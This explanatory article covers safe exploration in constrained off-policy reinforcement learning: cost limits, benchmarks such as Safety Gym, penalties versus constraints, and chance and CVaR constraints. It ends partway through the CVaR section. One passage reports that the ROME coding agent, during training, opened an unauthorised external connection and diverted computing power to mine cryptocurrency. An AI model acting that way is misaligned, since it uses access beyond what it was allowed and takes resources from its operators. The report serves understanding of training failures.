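# Safe exploration with constrained off-policy reinforcement learning

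## Reinforcement learning, stored experience and safe exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers have used it to play Go and StarCraft, drive cars and manage energy systems. When the agent controls a physical machine, some of its errors can injure people or break equipment. Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions while keeping unsafe behaviour within a set limit during learning. A common approach is to count unsafe behaviour as a cost, separate from reward, and cap the total. Constrained off-policy methods try to stay under this cap by learning from stored experience, much of it produced by earlier versions of the agent.

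### States, actions and value

At each step, the agent observes the state of the system it controls, such as the position and speed of a robot, and picks an action. The system then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The rule for picking actions is called the policy, usually written π. A policy can assign either a single action to each state or a probability to every action in that state.

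The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number just below 1, takes care of that: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. The action-value function Q then puts a figure on a single choice:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

This is the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and sticks to its policy from then on.

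Suppose a warehouse cart at a junction earns a reward of 10 when it reaches the loading bay and nothing before then, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. It reaches the bay on the second step if it takes the short aisle and on the fourth if it takes a detour. Q is therefore 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the short aisle and 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 for the detour, so a policy that chooses the action with the higher Q takes the short aisle. Neither value reflects whether people walk in that aisle. To account for them, the designer can record a separate cost of 1 for every step the cart spends too close to a person, with a second Q function that predicts future cost.

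### Actors, critics and the replay buffer

The agent does not know Q at the start and has to estimate it. Actor-critic methods use two neural networks, a critic that estimates Q and an actor that is the policy.

The critic learns from single steps. Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and landed in state s′. The critic's estimate of Q(s, a) ought to agree with

y = r + γQ(s′, a′),

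where a′ is the action the current policy would choose in s′. Training shrinks the squared gap between the two. In the warehouse, the critic first learns that the last step into the bay is worth 10. The next update at the junction uses that figure and arrives at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Value travels backwards like this, one step at a time. The actor, for its part, shifts its parameters in whatever direction raises the critic's score for the actions it picks. It therefore inherits the critic's mistakes, and it tends to seek them out, since an overrated action looks like a good one.

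Two algorithms of this kind are the usual starting points for off-policy work. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The objective at each step is r + αH, where r is the reward, H is the entropy (the spread) of the policy's action probabilities, and the temperature α sets how much that spread counts. The agent explores because the bonus rewards varied behaviour. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, whose actor outputs one definite action per state. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target y, which guards against overrating actions. It updates the actor less often than the critics so that the critics' errors can shrink first. TD3 explores by adding random noise to the actions it carries out,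 as *CTD4* (2024) explains. Both algorithms are still used as foundations for new methods. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026), for example, builds its constrained method on versions of SAC and TD3 that add an adjustable penalty on cost.

Because TD3 adds exploration noise to its actions, it involves two policies. The target policy is the one the agent is learning and will finally use. The behaviour policy chooses the actions during data collection. On-policy methods, such as the widely used PPO and TRPO, learn only from data that the current policy produced, so they need fresh data after each update. Off-policy methods can also learn from data that other or earlier policies produced.

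An off-policy method can keep past steps in a replay buffer and train repeatedly on random batches from it. The old data stay valid because each record (s, a, r, s′) describes how the system responded to an action, regardless of which policy chose it. Only the next action a′ in the target y depends on the policy, and the algorithm samples it from the current actor. If the records include cost, one collision can inform thousands of updates to the cost estimate.

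Reusing stored experience saves more interaction in some cases than in others. Fujimoto and colleagues gave several algorithms one million steps each to teach a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, to run. TD3, which learns from a replay buffer, reached an average return of 4,372, while PPO reached 1,083 and TRPO ended slightly below zero. But SAC, which also has a replay buffer, reached only 655, so stored experience helps only if the critic learns reliable value estimates from it. Off-policy methods seem to keep their advantage under cost limits. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), an off-policy method that builds on SAC, reached high task performance with fewer interactions than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard on-policy methods for constrained problems.

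When each interaction can do harm, learning from fewer interactions reduces harm as well as computing time. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their simpler robots for ten million steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps in every thousand. A run that stayed exactly at that limit would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. If a method learned the same behaviour in one million steps, with the same rate of unsafe steps, its run would contain 25,000. Ray and colleagues see a basic limit for learners that have neither a replay buffer nor a model of the environment, because such learners "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

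Most safe reinforcement learning is on-policy. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) explain why in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. When the same policy acts and learns, every update that brings it under the cost limit also brings data collection under the limit. In off-policy learning, the constraint applies to the target policy but a different policy collects the data, so data collection can exceed the limit even when the target policy meets it.

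### Two demands that people often confuse

"Safe reinforcement learning" can mean that the policy is safe at the end of training, regardless of how many crashes happened along the way, or that the agent behaves safely throughout training. The learning curve in *Safe Score Matching* (2026) shows how much the two can differ, since the method's cost peaks within the first 100,000 steps and stays low afterwards. That early peak is acceptable when the policy is trained in a simulator and then deployed, but it is a problem when training takes place on the real machine.

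The second demand gives safe exploration its name. Papers under that title go back at least to 2008. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) later included it in a short list of research problems for AI safety as a whole, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They observed that engineers can often rely on hard-coded rules, such as one that overrides a robot helicopter's policy and makes it climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works when the dangers are few and the designers know them all. They argued that nobody could list in advance every way an agent running a power grid might fail, so a more principled approach would be necessary. Later definitions still emphasise the learning process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), for example, defines safe exploration as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from that process.

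Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formulation of safe exploration and released Safety Gym, a set of test tasks for measuring progress. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes a factory robot arm that flails at random near workers in its first hours because it has not yet learned anything. A barrier can protect those workers, but not the people around a car that has to learn in traffic. Ray and colleagues also acknowledged that the constrained formulation defines which policies are acceptable but does not by itself provide a method for staying within the constraint while the agent explores.

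### The benchmark tasks and how they count cost

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot completes tasks in a cluttered space. The three robots are Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane; Car, which steers with two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and is much harder to control. In the Goal task the robot drives to a series of target positions, in Button it presses whichever button is lit, and in Push it moves a box to a target. The clutter includes hazards (circles on the floor that the robot must not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Level 2 tasks have more clutter than level 1 tasks, and the layout changes at random every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

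In the original suite, a step has a cost of 1 if it involves an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the customary cost limit of 25 allows the robot to act unsafely in 2.5 per cent of steps, on average.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt and extended the suite. They added a Circle task, in which the robot earns reward for circling quickly but must stay between two boundaries, and a family of velocity tasks, in which a legged robot earns more reward the faster it runs but incurs a cost of 1 for each step at which its speed, √(vₓ² + vᵧ²) for a robot on a plane, exceeds a limit. They also criticised the older suite's all-or-nothing cost, which counts a gentle brush against a vase the same as a violent collision, and favoured costs that grow with severity and add up across objects. A cost of 25 may therefore represent somewhat different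 behaviour in the two suites.

The table shows the average reward and cost per episode they reported for PPO, which ignores cost, and for PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty to keep cost below 25.

| Task and robot | What incurs cost | PPO: reward / cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 1, Point | entering hazards | 26.3 / 48.2 | 12.5 / 37.6 |
| Button, level 1, Car | hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | 15.7 / 398.8 | 0.1 / 11.9 |
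| Circle, level 1, Car | crossing a boundary | 21.9 / 208.7 | 17.9 / 20.6 |
| Velocity, Ant | exceeding the speed limit | 5,900 / 943.6 | 3,222 / 5.4 |

Without a constraint, the Ant agent breaks the speed limit on almost every step. With the constraint, it almost never does, but it loses nearly half its reward. On Button, the agent has more or less stopped doing the task, although its result looks equally safe. A cost figure therefore means little without the reward. PPO-Lagrangian fails to meet the limit on the Goal task.

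The cost limit varies between papers. Li and colleagues allow a cost of 5 per episode on velocity tasks and 10 on navigation tasks. In the driving simulator SMARTS, they set the limit close to zero, and a collision, leaving the road or a severe traffic violation adds 10 to the cost.

All of these benchmarks are simulations. A Safety Gym hazard is a coloured circle that has no physical substance, and Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by safety problems in robotics, not as exact models of them. Ji and colleagues warn that results may not carry over to complex real applications. Simulation also allows more trial and error than any physical robot would survive. In *CRAX*, a faster benchmark of the same family, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran every experiment for 500 million steps, and none of the seven safe methods they compared performed best on all tasks.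 An operator can use the benchmarks to rank methods by how often they act unsafely in simulation, but not to predict how often a given machine will be damaged.

### Training cost and test cost

Training cost is the cost the agent incurs while collecting data, and test cost is the cost the learned policy incurs in separate evaluation runs. Li and colleagues report that the two are identical for the on-policy methods in their comparison, because the same policy produces both. With off-policy methods, the two can differ widely.

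In their driving experiments, Li and colleagues trained each method once for 512,000 steps at a simulated intersection without traffic lights, then ran the finished policy 2,000 times. During training, ORAC, which actively seeks out promising actions, caused 3,589 collisions and road departures, while CAL, which deliberately leans towards high estimates of cost, caused 739. In the tests, ORAC had 18 collisions and CAL had 23. With only one training run per method, the difference in test collisions could easily be chance. The training gap is much harder to attribute to chance, and ORAC also had more than twice as many unsafe events as CAL in the other two traffic scenarios.

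*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that much benchmark work looks only at the return and cost of the final policy, which leaves out the cost incurred during training. Ray and colleagues had recommended also reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 per episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, a run whose average episode met the limit has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They acknowledge that the figure has weaknesses: a long low-cost stretch can offset a disastrous start, and a policy that swings between very safe and very unsafe can score the same as a steady one. If a single bad episode would wreck the machine, the curve of training cost over time is more informative than its average.

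## Why exploration is where hazards arise

Safety cost is often highest at the start of training, when the agent has no data on which actions are dangerous. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes the risk that comes from this ignorance from the risk inherent in the environment. If a robot's moves always have the same effect, it can learn where a hole is and never fall in again. On a slippery floor, some risk remains however much the robot learns. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that an agent exploring at random without prior knowledge must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable.

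### Exploration that ignores cost

The simplest exploration method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action on a small share of steps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that such methods make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. TD3's action noise has the same defect. Suppose the warehouse cart plans a path that stays 20 cm outside the zone that counts as too close to a person, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm shifts it sideways from that path at each step. The noise will put about 2.3 per cent of its steps inside the zone.

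SAC samples actions from a bell curve centred on the policy's mean action. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu et al., 2025) observes that the samples fall on either side of the mean without favouring lower-cost actions. The entropy bonus rewards a wider spread, whether or not the additional actions are safe. SAC-Lagrangian, a constrained version of SAC, counters this with a second critic that estimates cost. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes the method as balancing estimated reward, estimated cost and entropy with adjustable weights. The cost term can only steer the agent away from dangers that the cost critic has learned to predict, so it helps least early in training. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) concludes that maximising policy entropy is bad practice for teams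 of agents under strict safety requirements, and favours rewarding agents for reaching new observations instead.

Once the agent has learned where the dangers are, an entropy bonus can help keep it away from them. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) combined the bonus with penalties for failure in a grid world with a cliff. The learned path stayed further from the edge when the temperature α was higher. A safe policy can choose only among safe actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions there. This limit is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for four safe moves and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for two. States near the edge have fewer safe moves and therefore earn a smaller bonus. Massiani and colleagues stress that this benefit concerns the policy after successful learning. During learning, an agent that has not yet discovered the edge has no reason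 to avoid it.

Unlike random noise, optimistic exploration seeks out actions with uncertain effects. Suppose an agent estimates the value of a familiar action at 5, give or take 0.5, and that of an unfamiliar one at 4, give or take 2. An optimistic agent compares the upper ends, 5.5 and 6, and tries the unfamiliar action. This calculation does not distinguish an undiscovered shortcut from an undiscovered hazard. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, object that optimism assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes, whereas a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving well afterwards. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss. The proof requires inputs whose average distance from familiar ones is infinite, so it applies more to the worst case than to a typical robot.

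Too much caution can also keep an agent from reaching its goal. McCarthy and colleagues tested a cautious off-policy agent in a maze with a short, risky route to the goal and a long, safe one. Under some settings the agent took neither. They think it had explored too little and overestimated the cost of the long route, an error it could have corrected only by trying that route.

### How small risks add up

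A risk that looks negligible on one step can be large over an episode. If each step independently carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation, the agent has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the risk per step is 0.01 per cent, the chance is still about 9.5 per cent.

Violations tend to cluster because a robot that drifts into a hazard usually stays there for several steps. At the same average rate, clustering puts more violations in fewer episodes. Even if the steps are not independent, the chance of at least one violation never exceeds the sum of the risks at each step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses this bound to keep the total risk below ε over T steps by allowing a risk of ε/T at each step.

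If the total risk of a violation is limited to 5 per cent, the risk per step can be about one in 20,000 over 1,000 steps, but only about one in 20 million over a training run of one million steps. Trial runs are a poor way to confirm a risk that small. A million independent steps without a violation would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk per step is below about three in a million, which is 60 times the limit.

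### States from which failure is unavoidable

An agent can make the decisive mistake well before anything counts as a violation. Take a car that travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m.

If an obstacle is 20 m ahead, the car will hit it however hard it brakes. With full braking, it hits the obstacle about 1.4 seconds later, at roughly 8.9 m/s. A cost that records collisions stays at zero until the impact, so an agent that acts ten times a second would go through 13 steps with zero cost before the step in which it crashes.

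Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. An engineer can usually define a collision, but listing the irrecoverable states also requires knowing how the system moves. Massiani and colleagues use the control theory term *viability kernel* for the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever.

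A check of the present state would not flag the doomed car, because it has 20 m of clear road. A one-second forecast would also miss the danger, because after a second of full braking the car has covered 16 m and is still 4 m short of the obstacle. The forecast has to extend far enough to include the crash. For a car, Thomas and colleagues put the upper limit on this horizon at the time it takes to stop completely, which here is 2.5 seconds. A cost critic can provide such a forecast, since it estimates all the future cost of an action. But it learns from single steps, so the cost of the crash has to travel back through those 13 uneventful steps before it affects the decision that led to it.

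Delay also weakens penalties, because discounting shrinks whatever comes later. Thomas and colleagues calculated how large a penalty must be if an agent that reaches an unsafe state receives −C on every step from then on. The best policy will always choose a safe action over an unsafe one, where both are available, if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step and H is the longest possible delay, in steps, between the mistake and the failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps and 1.73 for a delay of 100.

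Whether a state is safe also depends on the policy in control. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated a similar braking task with steps of 0.1 seconds. A controller that looked only a few steps ahead crashed from some states in which immediate full braking would have prevented a crash. When it looked ten steps ahead, it stayed safe from almost every state in which a crash was avoidable. They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning, which could avoid a crash from only a small set of states after 10 training iterations. After 10,000 iterations, that set was close to the largest possible. An exploring agent is therefore in danger in some states where the finished policy would be safe, because it has not yet learned to brake.

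The agent also cannot always wait until it knows more. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) uses a pole balanced on a moving cart and a simulated drone, and both systems fail if the agent does nothing or acts at random.

### Why an agent without prior knowledge must sometimes fail

Suppose an agent faces two unfamiliar actions, one extremely good and the other catastrophic. It can't tell from its observations which is which, so it can only guess. Liaw and Plaut use this puzzle, the "Heaven or Hell problem", to show that no method can guarantee good results without some further assumption. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) cites a related proof that an agent cannot, in general, both approach the best achievable reward and stay safe throughout with high probability, even in the simplest problems,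 where it chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of actions.

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) calculated how many failures an agent suffers while learning which actions are unsafe. Their agent receives a signal of 1 when an action causes damage and 0 otherwise, and it permanently discards any action that causes damage. An action that causes damage with probability μ takes 1/μ tries on average to find, so the rarest failures take the longest. The agent needs about 100 tries to find an action that causes damage 1 per cent of the time, and about 10,000 to find one that causes damage once in 10,000 tries. If there are 20 unsafe actions, the agent suffers 20 failures by the time it has found them all.

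The total is finite, and Castellano and colleagues argue that finding the safe actions is easier than finding the best one. A method that generalises between similar states can need very few failures. In an example in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), an agent took 196 samples to learn a policy that was safe from nearly every state where safety was possible, and it entered the failure set four times. Four failures are trivial for a simulated robot but may be unacceptable for a car in traffic.

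An agent has to keep exploring to guarantee that its behaviour will eventually approach the best possible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that familiar goals requiring this kind of guarantee are unsuitable in environments where exploration can destroy the agent.

The limit applies to an agent whose only safety information is that a failure has occurred, so other information can lift it. A distance sensor, for example, gives a warning before any collision. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use a continuous measure like this, reasoning that a state close to a known safe one, and far from failure, is probably safe too. A teacher's demonstrations can show the agent which states to avoid. An accurate model of how the system moves lets the agent make its mistakes in predicted moves instead of real ones. Thomas and colleagues learned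 such a model during training and had far fewer violations on four simulated robots than methods without one, but they still had some, and their agent collected its first data with a random policy.

Safety guarantees are strongest when the agent already has a policy known to be safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) shows that an agent starting with a strictly safe policy can, with high probability, learn without any violations. If such a policy is known to exist but the agent does not have one, the guarantee weakens to a bound on total violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses a backup policy that takes over when the agent proposes a risky action. However, the agent then cannot explore whatever the backup policy rules out, even if that includes the best behaviour.

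All of these remedies require someone to define failure in advance. Developers at Alibaba ran into failures they had not defined while training ROME, a language-model agent built to write and run code. Their report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how the first warning came from a firewall, not the training curves, when it flagged security violations from the training servers. The team matched the alerts to episodes of reinforcement learning in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted computing capacity to mine cryptocurrency, although no task called for either. The matching times are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but weaker evidence that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning rather than the underlying language model. A cost limit would have made no difference unless someone had counted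 such actions as a cost.

### How off-policy learning cuts both ways

Off-policy learning needs fewer interactions, but this reduces harm only if the failure rate per interaction does not rise in proportion. A method that learns in a tenth of the steps but fails ten times as often per step does the same damage. In experiments by Thomas and colleagues, MBPO, which adds a learned model to SAC, needed relatively few interactions but had more violations than their safety-oriented version of it.

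The rate can rise because the agent may act with a different policy from the one under the constraint. In a standard textbook example, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff to reach a goal. Suppose it can move in four directions and picks one at random on a tenth of its steps. A quarter of those random moves go over the edge, so the risk of falling is 2.5 per cent for each step along the cliff and about 22 per cent for a walk of ten steps. Q-learning, an off-policy method, still learns the path along the edge, because it values each action as if no random moves would follow. SARSA, its on-policy counterpart, takes the random moves into account and learns a safer path.

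Under a cost limit, the same mismatch can hide the falls. The replay buffer contains every fall, but the cost critic assigns the cost of each fall to the random move that caused it, which the target policy would never make. The target policy's estimated cost is therefore zero, and the policy appears to meet the limit even though the agent falls on more than one walk in five.

The mismatch is smaller in SAC, because its target policy is random and its critics account for that randomness. When Massiani and colleagues gave an off-policy agent an entropy bonus on the cliff problem, it learned to keep its distance from the cliff. McCarthy and colleagues' optimistic method, ORAC, widens the mismatch by design, since it collects data with a separate exploratory policy used only for this purpose.

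## Writing safety as a constraint

The standard way to build a safety limit into a learning problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which Altman (1999) wrote the reference text. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a cost limit d. The agent has to find the policy π that solves

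maximise J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over starting states, chance events and the policy's random choices. A policy whose cost exceeds the limit is unacceptable however much reward it earns, and there is no benefit in reducing cost further once it is under the limit. Ray and colleagues think this suits safety requirements, because beyond some point reducing cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. In off-policy learning, π is the target policy, not the behaviour policy.

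In the warehouse cart example, the short aisle has a return of 9 and the detour 7.29. Suppose the short aisle also has an expected cost of 1, because people often walk there, and the detour has none. If the cost limit d is 0.25, the best policy takes the short aisle on a random quarter of its trips. Its expected cost is then 0.25 and its expected return is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 7.29 ≈ 7.72. An agent may need to randomise like this to get the highest return under a cost limit, but never needs to without one. A policy that outputs a single action for each state, like TD3's, could only take the detour to stay within the limit.

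A limit on average cost can also break Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the plan reaches. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the only optimal policy may violate this principle. Suppose a robot starts each episode in one of two rooms, with equal probability. Its best plan has a cost of 50 in the first room and 0 in the second, so the average meets a limit of 25. Once the robot is in the first room, however, the plan's cost is twice the limit. Constraints on each run avoid the problem.

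### A limit or a penalty

Instead of using a constraint, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, so that the agent maximises r − λc for some λ chosen in advance. In the warehouse, the short aisle is then worth 9 − λ and the detour 7.29. The cart always takes the short aisle if λ is below 1.71 and never does if λ is higher. At exactly 1.71 it has no preference, so no fixed penalty reliably produces the policy that uses the short aisle on a quarter of trips. The designer also can't calculate 1.71 without the two returns, which the agent has yet to learn. If the reward at the loading bay doubled, the critical penalty would double too, but the limit of 0.25 would mean the same as before.

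Ray and colleagues argue that a designer cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also expect costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties across deep learning.

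One advantage of penalties is that any standard algorithm can maximise r − λc without modification and without adjusting a second quantity during training. The exact size of the penalty also matters less if the operator wants no failures at all, because in principle any sufficiently large penalty will work. Thomas and colleagues give a formula for how large it must be. Many constrained methods also use a penalty internally, but adjust λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as they learn.

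Someone still has to choose the limit d and design the cost c. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that a badly designed cost can make an agent unsafe just as a badly designed reward can, so constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. The choice of d can be fairly arbitrary. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, set it to the average cost of an agent trained without any constraint. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, postpone the choice until after training. Their agent receives the limit as an input and is trained with limits drawn at random between 0 and 30, so an operator can compare the return at several limits before picking one.

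A limit is therefore better than a penalty when the operator can specify a tolerable amount of unsafe behaviour that is above zero. If no unsafe behaviour is tolerable, a large penalty may work just as well.

### From an engineering limit to a cost

Suppose a grid operator wants to keep the voltage v, measured as a multiple of its nominal value, between 0.95 and 1.05. A binary cost is 1 when v is outside this range and 0 otherwise. A graded cost can measure the excess, max(0, |v − 1| − 0.05), or the squared deviation, (v − 1)².

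| Voltage | Binary cost | Excess | Squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (within limits) | 0 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| 0.94 (slight dip) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0036 |
| 0.80 (near collapse) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.0400 |

With the binary cost, d is the number of steps that the voltage may spend out of range, but a near collapse to 0.80 has the same cost as a slight dip to 0.94. The excess is 15 times as large for the near collapse, but it makes d harder to interpret, since a total of 0.15 could come from one step at 0.80 or 15 steps at 0.94. The squared deviation also assigns a cost to permitted voltages. A thousand steps at 0.97 would total 0.9, slightly more than the total for 22 steps at 0.80.

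*Make Safe Decisions in Power System* (Bi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these ideas. Its agent prevents voltage collapse after a fault by cutting off some electricity demand. The agent receives a large fixed penalty if the lowest voltage in the grid is at or below 0.8 shortly after it acts. Otherwise, it loses reward in proportion to the demand it cuts off and the squared voltage deviation. Because penalties cannot guarantee that an agent respects a hard limit, Bi and colleagues add a separate requirement that the grid be stable after the fault.

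Total cost also ignores how violations are spread over time. Twenty-five isolated unsafe steps give the same total as 25 in a row, although a machine may survive only the isolated ones. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* therefore proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, averaged over episodes. This measure would be 1 for the isolated steps and 25 for the consecutive ones.

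When there are several hazards, the designer can give each its own cost and limit, though the usual benchmark adds the costs together. Moghimi and Ávila Pires separated three costs in the level 2 Goal task for the Car robot: entering hazards, touching vases and setting vases in motion. With all three limits at zero, the return was about −0.3. Raising only the hazard limit to 25 brought it to 2.4, and raising only the limit on moving vases brought it to 6.6, so the limit on moving vases reduced the return more. With three separate limits of 15, the agent reached a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, whereas their version with a single combined limit reached 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

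### Converting an episode limit

Benchmarks usually state the limit as a plain total for the episode, but the cost critic in an off-policy method estimates a discounted sum. To convert one to the other, spread the limit evenly over the episode. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, and with γ = 0.99 this gives

0.025 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) ≈ 0.025 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.5.

The conversion is accurate only if the agent incurs cost at a steady rate. Twenty-five unsafe steps at the start of an episode have a discounted cost of 22.2, almost nine times the converted limit. If the same 25 steps begin at step 500, their discounted cost, measured from the start of the episode, is 0.15. An agent could act unsafely on all of the last 500 steps, for an episode total of 500 instead of 25, and its discounted cost would be only 0.65, well within the limit of 2.5. A designer who cares about the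 whole episode should also check the undiscounted total.

### What a limit on the average allows

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. The average is 25, so the policy satisfies a limit of 25 on average cost. If each unit of cost is a step the cart spends too close to a person, the cart still endangers someone for a quarter of the tenth episode.

A trained agent can meet a limit on average cost and still exceed that limit in many episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained an agent with a limit of 25 on average cost in the level 1 Goal task for the Car robot. Its average cost was 24.4, but 36 per cent of its episodes exceeded 25, and those episodes averaged 46.

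Cost can vary with starting position even when a system's movements contain no randomness. Sootla and colleagues found this on a simulated double pendulum with two methods that limit average cost, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. The learned policies prioritized the task from some starting positions, incurring a high cost, but prioritized safety from others, which brought the average within the limit.

A limit on average cost suits costs that add up and can be offset by lower costs at other times, such as gearbox wear or fuel consumption. It is poorly suited to harm that later good behaviour cannot undo.

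### Limits on the probability of a violation

An operator can limit how often anything goes wrong instead:

P(the episode contains at least one unsafe state) ≤ δ.

A variant, P(total cost > d) ≤ δ, allows some cost in each episode and limits how often the total exceeds d. Both are called chance constraints. Neither accounts for severity, so an episode that exceeds d by 1 counts the same as one that exceeds it by 1,000.

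Chance constraints are also harder to work with. An expected cost is a sum over states and actions, with each cost multiplied by the expected number of visits. Expected reward has the same form, so a CMDP with known transition probabilities becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, explain that a chance constraint breaks this structure because it depends on the whole episode. For example, a second unsafe step adds to the total cost but doesn't make the episode any more likely to contain a violation.

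Their solution is to keep track of the remaining budget b. Let q(s, b) be the probability that the agent will exceed its budget, given its state s and what it has left. Leaving aside discounting and the step count,

q(s, b) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, b − c(s, a)),

and at the end q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. The probability can now travel backwards one step at a time, as value does in ordinary reinforcement learning. Lu and Yi round each cost up and the starting budget down, so that rounding can only overstate the risk. They also proved how much data this takes, with upper and lower bounds that nearly match. The proof assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state at will, which an agent exploring with a real machine can't do, and that a suitable planning method is available.

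A simpler method is to limit expected cost tightly enough that it also limits the probability of a violation. If every unsafe step costs 1, an episode with a violation costs at least 1, so the probability of a violation is at most the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. Limiting that number to 0.05 keeps the probability to 5 per cent or less. The customary limit of 25 guarantees nothing about the probability, which can never exceed 1 anyway. However, a tight limit on expected cost can be much stricter than necessary. A policy that enters a hazard in 1 per cent of episodes and stays there for 50 steps averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, which is ten times the limit of 0.05, even though the policy easily meets the 5 per cent target.

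Discounting weakens this guarantee because late violations contribute little to the cost. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) calculated that if a designer converts the limit by spreading it evenly over the episode, the bound on the probability rises from δ to δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵏ over the steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For an episode of 1,000 steps and a target of 5 per cent, the bound is 5.3 per cent with γ = 0.9999 and 8.6 per cent with γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.99, κ is about 2,300, so the bound exceeds 100 per cent and is uninformative. Dividing the limit by κ restores the full guarantee, but at γ = 0.99 that would leave a limit close to zero. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless got better results in practice with discounting, combined with a smoother cost that encourages the agent to keep away from the edge of the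 safe region.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the cost over the worst outcomes only. For the worst fraction q of episodes and total cost C, the constraint is CVaR_q(C) ≤ d, where

CVaR_q(C) = minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / q }.

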